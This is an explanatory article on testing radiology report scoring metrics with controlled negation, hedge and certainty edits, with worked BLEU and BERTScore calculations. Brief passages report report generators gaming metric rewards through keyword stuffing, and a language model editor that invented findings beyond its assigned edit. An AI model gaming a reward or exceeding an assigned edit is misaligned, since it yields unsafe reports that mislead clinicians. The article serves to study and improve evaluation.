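# Negation and hedge perturbation tests of radiology report metrics, measured against radiologists' error ratings

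## Radiology reports, automatic scores and the logic of a controlled edit

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical image. Software can now draft such reports, and developers grade the drafts largely with scoring programs. A scoring program compares the draft (the candidate report) with the report a radiologist wrote for the same image (the reference report) and returns a score. A perturbation test checks the scoring program by making one recorded change to a report, such as deleting the word "no" or inserting "possibly", and measuring how far the score moves. Deleting "no" can make a report describe a disease the patient doesn't have, so a score that hardly moves after such a deletion is a poor guide to whether a report is safe to use.

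### What a chest X-ray report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that a report start with the patient's details and relevant clinical information, including the indication (the reason for the examination). The body follows, with the findings and any comparison with earlier images, and then an impression, which gives a diagnosis where possible and suggests follow-up where needed. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, illustrates the two parts that matter most for scoring, the findings and the impression. The findings might read "There is a small right pleural effusion; the heart size is normal" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung), and the impression "Small right pleural effusion; no other acute abnormality".

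A finding's status in a report can be present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Readers disagree about what it means when a finding is not mentioned. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a guide for patients, explains that when a report covers an area without discussing it, the radiologist usually looked and found no problem. But McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, cites work by Bosmans and colleagues in which half of the referring doctors believed that the radiologist might not have looked at a feature the report left out. Radiologists therefore have a reason to state explicitly that a finding is absent.

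Radiologists don't write down every absence, though. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined which ones they report, using the training portion of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. For each condition, they excluded reports that called it present or uncertain, then measured how often the remaining reports explicitly denied it. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), 42.7% did so when the indication mentioned the condition and 9.1% when it did not. For pneumonia, the rates were 25.0% and 8.9%. Of the thirteen conditions, only cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, showed no significant difference. A phrase like "no pneumothorax" is often the answer to the referring doctor's question, so it is important to get it right.

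Nguyen and colleagues count about one negative mention for every three positive ones in the training reports. This probably understates how much of the language is negative. The averages in their table only add up if the summary label "No Finding", which is on 41.3% of the reports, counts as a positive mention and the reports with that label contribute no negative mentions. Yet a typical sentence in a normal report, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", is negative.

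Perturbation tests also alter hedges. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, define hedging as unclear or evasive language that avoids a definitive statement. Because that definition implies a fault, a neutral one works better for perturbation tests. Here, a hedge is any word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a finding, whether or not the radiologist had good grounds for doubt. Zafar and colleagues sort certainty phrases into three grades, with "consistent with" and "likely" at the top, "possible" and "may represent" in the middle, and "unlikely" at the bottom.

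Hedging words can change what the referring doctor does next. Zafar and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Rosenkrantz that the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after the wording "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". The degree of certainty also carries information about the patient. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, the share of patients who had appendicitis rose with each step of certainty in the CT report. But some of the hedging in that study was loose wording. When reviewers reassessed the report text against fixed certainty thresholds, without looking at the images again, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. So inserting "possibly" may do serious harm in one sentence and almost none in another, and its severity is harder to judge than that of deleting "no".

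Negation and hedging also overlap. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) lists "no evidence of", "no definite" and "no obvious" among the phrases that diminish a report's certainty, but a doctor will usually read "no evidence of pneumonia" as a denial. Alzughaibi writes that reversing such a phrase can lead to unnecessary treatment if the report falsely affirms a finding, or to delayed follow-up if it falsely denies one. He considers the false denial more dangerous.

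### Four automatic scores

BLEU was designed for machine translation. It counts the word sequences, usually one to four words long, that the candidate shares with the reference, and does not measure what the words mean.

BERTScore replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and the text around it. It then matches words across the two reports by the similarity of their embeddings, so a synonym can score nearly as high as an exact match.

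CheXbert F1 uses a program called CheXbert to label each report with categories from a list of 14, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion. The score measures how well the two reports' labels agree, using F1, an average that is high only if the candidate has few false labels and few missing ones.

RadGraph F1 uses a trained extraction model to turn each report into a graph of findings and body parts, joined by relations such as the location of a finding. The score is an F1 for the overlap between the two reports' graphs.

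Each of the four names covers more than one calculation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose software package *RadEval* collects these and other scores, point out that earlier studies computed BERTScore with different language models and settings, and that versions of RadGraph F1 differ in what they accept as a match. A perturbation result for one implementation may therefore not hold for another with the same name.

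### What a controlled edit isolates

Write *s*(*c*, *r*) for the score of a candidate *c* against a reference *r*. The tester edits *c* to produce *c′*, scores both versions against the same reference, and takes the difference:

$$\text{drop} = s(c, r) - s(c', r)$$

Because both terms use the same reference, scoring program and words outside the edit, only the edit can account for the difference. Often *c* is the reference itself, so the comparison starts from a perfect match.

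The patient guide includes the line "Lungs are clear. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." If the tester deletes "No", the other seven words stay in their original order, but two findings change from absent to present, which makes the edit a harmful negation flip.

The deletion changed the meaning, but it also made the text one word shorter and left a slightly odd sentence, which may explain some of the drop in score. A control edit can test for this. It is a clinically harmless change of the same size, such as deleting "The" from "The heart size is normal". If both deletions lower the score by the same amount, the drop reflects only the missing word.

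A good score then has to meet two requirements:

- a harmful edit produces a large drop;
- a harmless edit produces a small one.

A metric should drop when an edit changes a report's clinical meaning and stay about the same when it doesn't. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A score that returned 1 for identical texts and 0 for everything else would fall from 1 to 0 after every negation flip, but also after the deletion of a single "The". A score that always returned 0.5 would not change after any edit, harmful or harmless. Only the difference between the two drops is therefore informative. How large it should be depends on how serious the error is, so the tests also need clinicians' judgments, such as the error counts in the ReXVal dataset.

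The second requirement matters in practice. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026), a paper on training a report generator, compares a normal reference report with two candidates. The first is a fluent paraphrase with nearly the same clinical content, in which the normal heart size becomes an unremarkable cardiac silhouette. Its RadGraph F1 is only 0.500 and its BLEU is 0.167. The second consists of repeated keywords, including the string "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no", and nobody could safely tell from it what the patient has. Its BLEU is 0.029, but its RadGraph F1 is 0.750, 50% higher than the paraphrase's. This is one example, chosen to make a point, and both candidates differ from the reference in many places, so it can't show how much each change affected the scores. But it does show that harmless rewording can lower a score substantially, and that a report can score well on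 extracted findings without being legible.

### Why correlation with human ratings is not enough

The more usual way to validate a score is to collect ordinary pairs of candidate and reference reports, have radiologists count the errors in each candidate, and check whether the score falls as the count rises. The standard statistic is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from -1 to 1 that measures how often two rankings order pairs of items the same way. A good score has a clearly negative tau with the error count.

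An ordinary candidate report contains several kinds of error at once. A poor draft may omit two findings, place a third on the wrong side and drop a "no", all in wording very different from the radiologist's. A metric can rank such drafts fairly well because it penalizes the omissions, even if the missing "no" has no effect on the score.

This problem is worse when negation flips are rare. Suppose that 5 of 200 candidates contain one, and that a score ranks the other 195 perfectly but gets every comparison involving those five wrong. Those comparisons make up about 5% of the total, so the magnitude of tau would still be 0.90, which would look excellent despite the errors on negation.

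In the data that Xu and colleagues released, a metric's correlation with radiologists' error counts can depend heavily on which reports are compared and which errors are counted. Radiologists marked errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 reference reports. With all candidates pooled, CheXbert's tau against the number of clinically significant errors was 0.074, slightly in the wrong direction. It was -0.503 when candidates were compared only with others for the same reference and only omitted findings were counted. For falsely reported findings, which is roughly where a deleted "no" would fall, the best-placed score was GREEN, which uses a language model to identify errors. Its tau was only -0.082, with a confidence interval that included zero. None of the error categories separates negation from other false findings, and a changed hedge fits none of them well.

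For the same scores and ratings, tau also depended on how the reports were grouped. BLEU's tau was 0.034 over the pooled candidates and -0.153 within references, while BERTScore's was -0.027 pooled and -0.160 within references. Both pooled values were indistinguishable from zero, and both within-reference values were reliably negative.

Correlation studies have the advantage of covering the errors that report generators actually make, whereas a controlled edit covers only an error that the tester thought of. But averaging over ordinary reports does not settle whether a score responds to a lost negation, which a controlled edit tests directly.

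### Scores as selection criteria and training rewards

The question matters in practice because developers use these scores to choose between models and sometimes train models to maximise them. The choice of score can change which model ranks first. In the MIMIC-CXR comparison in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model led on BLEU, a second on BERTScore and a third on RadGraph F1. The choice matters even more in training, where a model can learn errors that the score rewards. For each X-ray, the generator that Guo and colleagues built drafts several reports, the training program computes each draft's BLEU score against the reference, and the update makes drafts that score above the group's average more likely. A draft that copies the radiologist's phrasing but loses a "no" can therefore score higher than a correct draft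 in different words, and the training will then push the model towards the error. Guo and colleagues chose BLEU because they found that RadGraph F1 as a reward was open to keyword stuffing, and that training on CheXpert F1, a close relative of CheXbert F1 with an older labelling program, collapsed early. Their choice worked by the usual measures, since the reinforcement stage raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506. But CheXpert F1 is also an automatic score, and before this stage CheXpert F1 and BLEU agreed on whether a draft was better or worse than its group's average in only 75.6% of cases.

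## How negation flips, hedges and certainty swaps are written into a report

Take this 21-word text as the reference report:

> The heart is mildly enlarged. There is no pneumothorax. There is a small left pleural effusion. The lungs are otherwise clear.

Each of three edits turns it into a different candidate report:

- Edit A changes "no pneumothorax" to "a pneumothorax".
- Edit B changes "is a small" to "is possibly a small".
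- Control C changes "mildly" to "slightly".

Edit A flips a negation, so the report describes air around the lung where the radiologist saw none. Edit B inserts a hedge, so an effusion that the radiologist was sure of becomes a possibility. Control C replaces a word with a near-synonym, so a doctor would act on the sentence in the same way. Each edit changes a single word, but such small edits take some care to make in a real report.

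### From a report to a recorded edit

The tester first needs a report that contains something to edit. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), which creates faulty reports, sets a condition for where each type of edit can be used. For example, it swaps "left" and "right" only in conclusions that contain one of those words. Likewise, a tester can only remove a hedge from a report that has one. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used keyword filters to find suitable reports when they sampled 2,000 from MIMIC-CXR. They also sampled from four length bands, from under 200 characters to over 500, because some kinds of error need more text than others.

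Because of such conditions, the edited reports aren't a random sample. Nguyen and colleagues found a link between indications and denials, so the reports available for an edit like Edit A come disproportionately from patients with a suspected pneumothorax.

Next, the tester locates the words that set the finding's status and works out how many findings they cover. In the 21-word report, "no" covers only the pneumothorax. In "no effusion or pneumothorax" it covers both findings, so deleting it affects both. The result is also ambiguous, because "effusion or pneumothorax" strictly means that the patient has at least one of the two. In their edits of spine MRI reports, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Fluency*) avoid this ambiguity by also changing "or" to "and". Their rule turns "no disc protrusion or herniation noted" into "disc protrusion and herniation noted", which still flips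 two findings at once. To flip only one, a tester has to split the sentence, which changes more words, or choose a sentence with a single finding.

Adjectives cause a similar problem in the other direction. "There is no small left pleural effusion" does not rule out a large one. To state that there is no effusion at all, the tester must also delete "small".

The edit should change as few words as possible. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of edited chest X-ray reports with clinicians' judgments, pairs "No evidence of pneumothorax" with "Pneumothorax is present". This is a clear clinical error, but the edit keeps only one of the original four words, so a drop in score reflects the new sentence structure as well as the new meaning. Deleting "No" would have reversed the finding in one change. Edit A, which replaces "no" with "a", also preserves the grammar and the word count.

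The tester then rereads the whole report, because a flip in one sentence can contradict another. Radiologists often repeat an important finding in the impression. If the findings section now has "a pneumothorax" and the impression still has "no pneumothorax", the candidate contains a contradiction, which is a different error from a false finding. Li and colleagues treat contradiction as a separate category. Their example is a report that describes clear lungs and then a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material). Lu and colleagues instruct their automatic evaluators to class contradictions as critical, a grade above other clinically significant errors.

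Searching for the finding's name won't catch every contradiction, since a closing line such as "Normal chest radiograph" also conflicts with a newly added pneumothorax. The tester can change every affected phrase, which makes the edit larger, or pick a finding that the report mentions once and doesn't summarise elsewhere. The 21-word report has no impression and mentions pneumothorax once. Its last sentence remains consistent after Edit A, because a pneumothorax lies outside the lung and "otherwise" allows for exceptions. A radiologist would normally give the side and size of a pneumothorax, which Edit A omits, but adding them would introduce new facts and more new words.

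Finally, the tester records the original and new wording, the finding, its status before and after, and the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. The record should include the direction of each flip, because averaging over both directions would hide any difference between a metric's scores for false denials and false affirmations. A clinician should rate severity in a separate entry.

### Editing by rule, by hand and by language model

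Palau and colleagues wrote fixed rules that remove or replace common negation words, including "no", "not", "without" and "absence". Where deletion alone would leave a broken or implausible sentence, the rules substitute a whole phrase, so "negative for" becomes "positive for". Their program always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone with the rules can work out exactly which words changed.

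The program applies these rules without regard to context, though. It changes negations throughout the report, so a report with five denials may end up with five false findings, and we can't tell from the drop in its score how much one false finding matters. Another rule turns "no significant" into "significant". A radiologist who writes "no significant nerve root compression" may have seen a little compression, in which case the edit exaggerates the finding as well as reversing the denial.

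Deleting a negation word to create a false finding can instead create a false denial. For example, "Pneumothorax could not be excluded" leaves the finding uncertain, but deleting "not" produces "Pneumothorax could be excluded", which a doctor would read as ruling out pneumothorax.

A rule also cannot establish whether a substitution does harm. Palau and colleagues describe exchanging "disc herniation" and "disc bulge" as a clinically significant error in their main text, but as preserving the diagnosis in their supplement. The main text seems right to treat the two as distinct conditions, but the program would make the same substitution either way.

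A human editor can avoid most of these mistakes by reading the sentence. In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024) made 979 altered reports by hand from 440 chest X-ray cases in MIMIC-CXR. They removed whole sentences, changed single words for a finding's location or severity, and paired normal reports with a standard normal text. None of their six types of edit targets a negation or a hedge, so the dataset is more useful as an example of careful editing than as a source of negation flips. The main drawback of editing by hand is the labour. Even Li and colleagues, who used a language model to do the rewriting for their 400 pairs, say that manual checking limits how far their method can scale.

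Language models can rewrite thousands of reports and repair the grammar, but they may change more than the tester wanted. *RaTEScore* (2024), which introduces a score of the same name, used very loose instructions to have Mixtral 8x7B rewrite 847 reports twice, once in synonyms that kept the meaning and once with the opposite meaning. Using the same reports for the harmless and harmful versions is a good design, but a whole report has no single opposite. The opposite of a mildly enlarged heart could be a normal heart, a small one or a severely enlarged one, and the model makes such a choice for every sentence. Some rewrites also fail outright. In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored only 599 of 847 such sets of original, synonym and antonym reports, after excluding failed rewrites and text that did not describe findings.

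In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one, two or multiple errors into CT reports. The model mainly introduced errors of side and negation, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not independently validate the edits. A metric's score for a report with "one error" may therefore reflect a wrong side, a lost negation or an edit that failed.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to insert exactly one, two or three errors of a given type, either false findings or missing ones, with instructions to preserve everything else. GPT-4.1 then separately checks whether the change is plausible for the type of scan and the part of the body. If it isn't, the model redoes the edit up to five times, and the researchers exclude the report if every attempt fails. One weakness is that the same model does the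 editing and the checking. Another is that an edit can be medically plausible even if the model has also altered other sentences. A word-by-word comparison of the two texts would reveal such alterations without a language model.

Clinicians can catch errors that neither check would find. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 change one aspect of each report, such as its negations or its expressions of uncertainty, and experienced clinicians reviewed every pair. Lu and colleagues generated 4,000 further pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a clinician reviewed a random sample of 400 and flagged 28 (7%). If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 280 faulty pairs.

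In one flagged pair, the edited report was identical to the original. In another, the model was supposed to make a harmless change to a negation but only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". In a third, the assigned error was "noise", which in this scheme means spelling and grammar mistakes, but the model apparently took it to mean noise in the image. It invented severe motion artifact (blurring from the patient's movement), changed a denial of free air in the abdomen to say that free air "cannot be excluded", and recommended repeat imaging.

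Lu and colleagues told the model to leave the rest of the report unchanged, but they also let its length vary by 20%. In a 50-word report that is ten words, while a negation flip often needs only one. Tests of single negations and hedges probably work best when a rule proposes each edit and a person approves it, because the edits are so short that a language model's fluency adds little.

### Six types of edit

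A tester can flip a negation in either direction, insert or remove a hedge, or use a certainty swap to raise or lower the stated certainty.

| Type of edit | Original wording | Edited wording | Finding status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation flip, absent to present | There is no pneumothorax. | There is a pneumothorax. | Absent to present |
| Negation flip, present to absent | There is a small left pleural effusion. | There is no left pleural effusion. | Present to absent |
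| Hedge inserted | There is a small left pleural effusion. | There is possibly a small left pleural effusion. | Present to uncertain |
| Hedge removed | There is possible pneumonia. | There is pneumonia. | Uncertain to present |
| Certainty raised | Possible pneumonia. | Likely pneumonia. | Uncertain throughout |
| Certainty lowered | Likely pneumonia. | Possible pneumonia. | Uncertain throughout |

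The two certainty swaps in the table leave the finding's status as "uncertain", even though a doctor may treat a likely pneumonia differently from a possible one. A record of the status alone would not show these swaps, so the tester should also note the degree of certainty before and after each swap.

Some edits combine types. Changing "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax cannot be excluded" removes a denial and adds a hedge, which moves the finding from absent to uncertain. A hedge can also weaken a denial without removing it, as in "no definite effusion". "Definite" makes the absence less certain there but would make a finding that is present more certain, so the tester can't infer the direction of a certainty edit from the inserted word alone.

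Sorting the phrases into grades beforehand helps with certainty swaps. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* does this with words for how marked a finding is. "Faint" and "minimal" belong to the same tier, so exchanging them is harmless, while an exchange between tiers counts as an error. The three grades of certainty that Zafar and colleagues use could serve the same purpose. Changing "consistent with" to "likely" stays within their top grade and could be a control edit. Changing "likely" to "possible" crosses into the middle grade and would be a candidate for a harmful edit, though crossing a grade doesn't always do harm.

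### Why the form of an edit does not fix its severity

Li and colleagues give two examples of changed certainty that differ in severity. The first adds a hedge, changing "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion". This error is clinically insignificant because a doctor will usually take both sentences to mean there is no effusion. The second removes a hedge, changing a report that calls pneumonia "radiographically indeterminate" to "Pneumonia exists". This error is significant because a doctor who believes the edited report might start antibiotics and stop looking for another cause.

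Removing doubt can also be an insignificant error, as in a third pair from the same dataset. "A possible infiltrate is suggested" becomes "An infiltrate is likely present" (an infiltrate is a hazy area in the lung). The edit raises the certainty from the middle grade to the top grade of the scale that Zafar and colleagues use. It is probably harmless because both versions leave the doctor with a suspected infiltrate to weigh against the patient's symptoms, whereas "Pneumonia exists" leaves much less to weigh.

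Adding doubt isn't always safe either, as the follow-up imaging after Rosenkrantz's hedged cyst wording suggests. The language model labelled the edit saying free air "cannot be excluded" as significant, but the clinician working with Lu and colleagues judged it insignificant. The edit would lead to a repeat image and, in the clinician's view, to no serious consequence. One clinician's judgement doesn't settle which label is right. An unnecessary repeat image is a modest harm for most patients, but free air can be a sign of a perforated bowel, and a false alarm might lead to urgent tests.

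Negation flips vary in severity too, although they are more often serious. Edit A could lead a doctor to prepare for a chest drain that the patient doesn't need, while falsely adding an old, healed rib fracture might not change the patient's care. The type of edit is therefore a poor substitute for a judgment of severity. Severity depends on whether the doctor would do something different, which varies with the finding, the surrounding text and the patient.

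### Matching each harmful edit with a control

A control edit isolates the effect of the harm only if it matches the harmful edit in everything except clinical meaning. In particular, it should change the same amount of text in the same context.

Suppose a score is the share of words that an edit leaves unchanged. Replacing one word in a 50-word report gives 0.98, and replacing one word in a five-word sentence gives 0.80. If the harmful edit is in the long report and the harmless edit is in the short sentence, the harmful one gets the higher score. A tester might conclude that clinical content affected the scores, when the difference comes only from the length of the text.

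ReEvalMed has this kind of imbalance by design. In the pairs with significant errors, Li and colleagues kept substantial surrounding text so that the error would be the main difference. In the pairs with insignificant errors, they reduced the surrounding text, sometimes keeping only the altered part, so that scores would not be high merely because the reports looked alike. Although each choice is reasonable alone, together they tend to lower the scores of harmless edits relative to harmful ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in a separate test, where every score was higher for the group with one significant error than for the group with minor errors. They attribute this to larger wording changes in the minor group.

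Making both edits in the same report removes the imbalance in context. Write *c*ₕ for the candidate *c* after the harmful edit and *c*ₖ for *c* after the control edit. The extra drop due to the harm is the harmful edit's drop minus the control's drop:

$$[s(c,r)-s(c_h,r)]-[s(c,r)-s(c_k,r)] = s(c_k,r)-s(c_h,r)$$

The unedited candidate's score cancels out, so the tester only has to compare the scores of the two edited versions. The result is positive if the harmful edit lowered the score more than the harmless control did, zero if both lowered it equally, and negative if the control lowered it more.

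Dawidowicz and colleagues came close to this design. They compared one-word changes to a finding's location or severity with one-word changes to uninformative words such as "the" and "there". They also compared removing a sentence about a disease with removing one irrelevant to the image, such as a remark that somebody called the nurse. The one-word comparison has two weaknesses. It used only 133 controls for 187 location edits and 95 severity edits, so not every harmful edit can have had its own control. The controls also replaced an ordinary word with a placeholder for an unknown word, whereas the harmful edits used real words. A score based on a language model may respond to the placeholder because it is unusual text, and BERTScore fell slightly further for the controls than for the wrong locations.

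Control C uses a real synonym instead of the placeholder, and Palau and colleagues include the same substitution, "mild" to "slight", in their list of harmless paraphrases. The control closely matches Edit A because both replace one word with another in the same report, at the second-to-last position in a sentence. However, "no" and "a" are much more common than "mildly" and "slightly", so a score that gives more weight to rare words could penalise the control for that reason alone. Using several controls per harmful edit would reduce the influence of any one word.

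Control C matches Edit B less closely because Edit B inserts a word, lengthening the report to 22 words. A stricter control would insert a word that doesn't change the finding in the same place, as in "There is also a small left pleural effusion". If a score fell more for "possibly" than for "also", the added length could not explain the difference.

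## What one changed word does to BLEU and BERTScore

BLEU gives the same score to Edit A, which introduces a false pneumothorax, and to Control C, which replaces "mildly" with "slightly". BERTScore can in principle score them differently, but its formula limits how much one word can change the score.

### The BLEU formula

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001), in *Bleu*, built the score from n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each *n*, the program counts the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. This gives a precision:

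$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}_c(g),\ \text{count}_r(g))}{\sum_g \text{count}_c(g)}$$

*g* runs over the different n-grams in the candidate *c*, and *r* is the reference. The minimum "clips" each n-gram's count to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words of the candidate occur in the reference, but clipping counts only two of them because "the" occurs there twice.

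BLEU-*N* is the geometric mean of the precisions from single words up to *N*-word sequences, multiplied by a brevity penalty *BP*:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |c| > |r| \\ e^{\,1-|r|/|c|} & \text{if } |c| \le |r| \end{cases}$$

The bars denote length in words. Without the penalty, a candidate could score well with only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. Papineni and colleagues settled on *N* = 4, but radiology studies also use shorter sequences. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), a test of seven report metrics, used BLEU-2.

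### The running example in BLEU-2

In lower case and without punctuation, the reference report has 21 words and 20 adjacent pairs.

Edit A replaces "no" with "a". The reference does contain an "a", in "a small left pleural effusion", but Edit A's text now has two, so clipping withholds credit from one of them and the single-word precision is 20/21. Two pairs also lose their match. "A pneumothorax" does not occur in the reference, and "is a" occurs there once but twice in the edited text. The pair precision is therefore 18/20. The two texts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty:

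$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{18}{20}} = 0.926$$

For Control C, the reference does not contain "slightly", "is slightly" or "slightly enlarged". The fractions are again 20/21 and 18/20, so the score is also 0.926.

Edit B inserts "possibly", which brings the text to 22 words and 21 pairs of adjacent words. One word and two pairs have no match in the reference, so the matched fractions are 21/22 for words and 19/21 for pairs, and the BLEU score is 0.929. The stricter control, which inserts "also" in the same place, gives the same fractions.

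| Change to the reference report | Clinical effect | Single words | Pairs | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | False pneumothorax | 20/21 | 18/20 | 1 | 0.926 |
| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | None | 20/21 | 18/20 | 1 | 0.926 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | Effusion made uncertain | 21/22 | 19/21 | 1 | 0.929 |
| "also" inserted | None | 21/22 | 19/21 | 1 | 0.929 |
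| "no" deleted | False pneumothorax | 20/20 | 18/19 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| First "The" deleted | None | 20/20 | 19/19 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| "There is no" shortened to "No" | None | 19/19 | 17/18 | 0.900 | 0.875 |

The extra drop in BLEU due to harm is exactly zero, both for Edit A against Control C and for "possibly" against "also", because the fractions are identical. BLEU depends on whether n-grams match, so an unmatched "slightly" lowers the score as much as an unmatched "possibly".

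In the last row, BLEU scores a correct report well below the one with the false pneumothorax. The correct report uses "No pneumothorax" instead of "There is no pneumothorax", which radiologists often do and which doesn't change the meaning. It scores 0.875, mainly because it is two words shorter.

Deleting "no" lowers the score to 0.926, and so does deleting the "The" before "lungs". Deleting the first "The" in the report lowers the score by 0.025 less, because the first word belongs to only one pair of adjacent words and removing it creates no new, unmatched pair. The first "The" is therefore a poor control for "no", since comparing the two deletions would make the score look sensitive to negation.

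These values also depend on how the text is prepared. If the program counts each full stop as a word, Edit A and Control C both score 0.938.

### How the drop depends on report length and n-gram order

Suppose a candidate of *L* words matches the reference except for one word somewhere in the middle, which the editor has replaced or inserted. One of its *L* words has no match, and neither do two of its *L* − 1 pairs. BLEU-2 is then

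$$\sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L}\cdot\frac{L-3}{L-1}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{3}{L}} \approx 1-\frac{1.5}{L}$$

This gives 0.926 for *L* = 21 and 0.929 for *L* = 22, as in the table. Doubling the report's length roughly halves the drop.

The same reasoning works for longer sequences. A word in the middle of a report belongs to *n* of the *L* − *n* + 1 sequences of length *n*, so the precision falls to 1 − *n*/(*L* − *n* + 1). For a long report, the drop in BLEU-*N* is approximately the average of 1/*L*, 2/*L* and so on up to *N*/*L*, which is (*N* + 1)/(2*L*). The exact drops for one changed word are:

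| Length of candidate | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 words | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| 50 words | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 100 words | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| 200 words | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

A false pneumothorax is just as dangerous in a 200-word report as in a 21-word one, but it lowers BLEU-2 only about a tenth as much in the longer report. Switching to BLEU-4 increases the drop by the same amount for the error and the control, so it doesn't help distinguish harmful changes from harmless rewording.

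One changed word can lower BLEU sharply in a very short text. If the whole report is "There is no pneumothorax", changing "no" to "a" lowers BLEU-2 from 1 to 0.5. BLEU-4 falls to zero because no three-word sequence matches, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Papineni and colleagues knew a score could fall to zero this way, but expected it to be very rare in a test collection of reasonable size.

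All of this assumes a candidate that starts as a copy of the reference. A real draft shares fewer word sequences with the reference, so an edit has fewer matches to remove. If the draft says "The heart is mildly enlarged without pneumothorax", changing "without" to "with" turns a correct denial into a false finding but leaves BLEU unchanged, because the reference contains neither word. A test that only edits copies of the reference will therefore tend to overstate how much BLEU reacts to the same error in real drafts.

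### The BERTScore formula

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) computes its score from the embeddings, or vectors, of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Write **x**ᵢ for the vectors of the reference tokens and **y**ⱼ for those of the candidate tokens. Each token takes the most similar token in the other text as its match:

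$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, averages over the reference tokens, so it falls when the candidate leaves something out. Precision, *P*, averages over the candidate tokens, so it falls when the candidate adds something.

BERTScore's matching is "greedy", meaning that one token can be the best match for several others, so it has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. Edit A lost credit in BLEU because the reference contains only one "a". In BERTScore, the second "a" can match either that "a" or the "no" it replaced, whichever has the more similar vector.

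### Why "no" and "a" can have similar vectors

The models behind BERTScore learn mostly by predicting hidden words from their context. In "There is ___ pneumothorax", both "no" and "a" are good guesses. Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors, even when they give the sentence different meanings. In Edit A, the surrounding words are also identical in both texts, which makes the two vectors even more similar.

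Context could also have the opposite effect. The vector for "pneumothorax" depends partly on the word before it, so a model that represented negation well would give it a different vector after "no" than after "a". Changing that word would then lower the similarity of several tokens instead of one.

Evidence from general English suggests that standard models handle negation poorly. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, describe an experiment by Ettinger in which BERT, the model BERTScore is named after, had to fill in the category something belongs to. It gave the category that suited the affirmative sentence even after Ettinger added "not". They also cite a small test by Leung and colleagues, in which BERTScore was high between sentences and their negations.

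Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore has difficulty with factual errors. In one example, a translation referred to a lack of knowledge of English instead of German. Human judges ranked it 558th of 560 translations, while BLEU ranked it 313th and BERTScore 131st.

But BERTScore does detect some differences in meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it could separate true paraphrases from pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words to mean different things. They measured the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. BERTScore reached 0.685 and BLEU 0.527. BERTScore's vectors evidently carry some information about how words relate, but 0.685 is far from reliable.

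### One mismatch among many tokens

Averaging over tokens in BERTScore would dilute the effect of swapping "no" and "a" even if the model gave the two words quite different vectors. If each of these words has a best match with similarity *s*, every other token matches perfectly, and both texts have *L* tokens, then precision, recall and F1 all equal 1 − (1 − *s*)/*L*.

If the similarity *s* were 0.8, to take an illustrative value, the drop would be 0.2/21, or about 0.010, for the 21-word report and 0.002 for a 100-word report. If *s* were zero, the drop would be 1/*L*, the same as for BLEU-1. Only a negative similarity or changes in the neighbouring tokens' vectors could make the drop larger than that.

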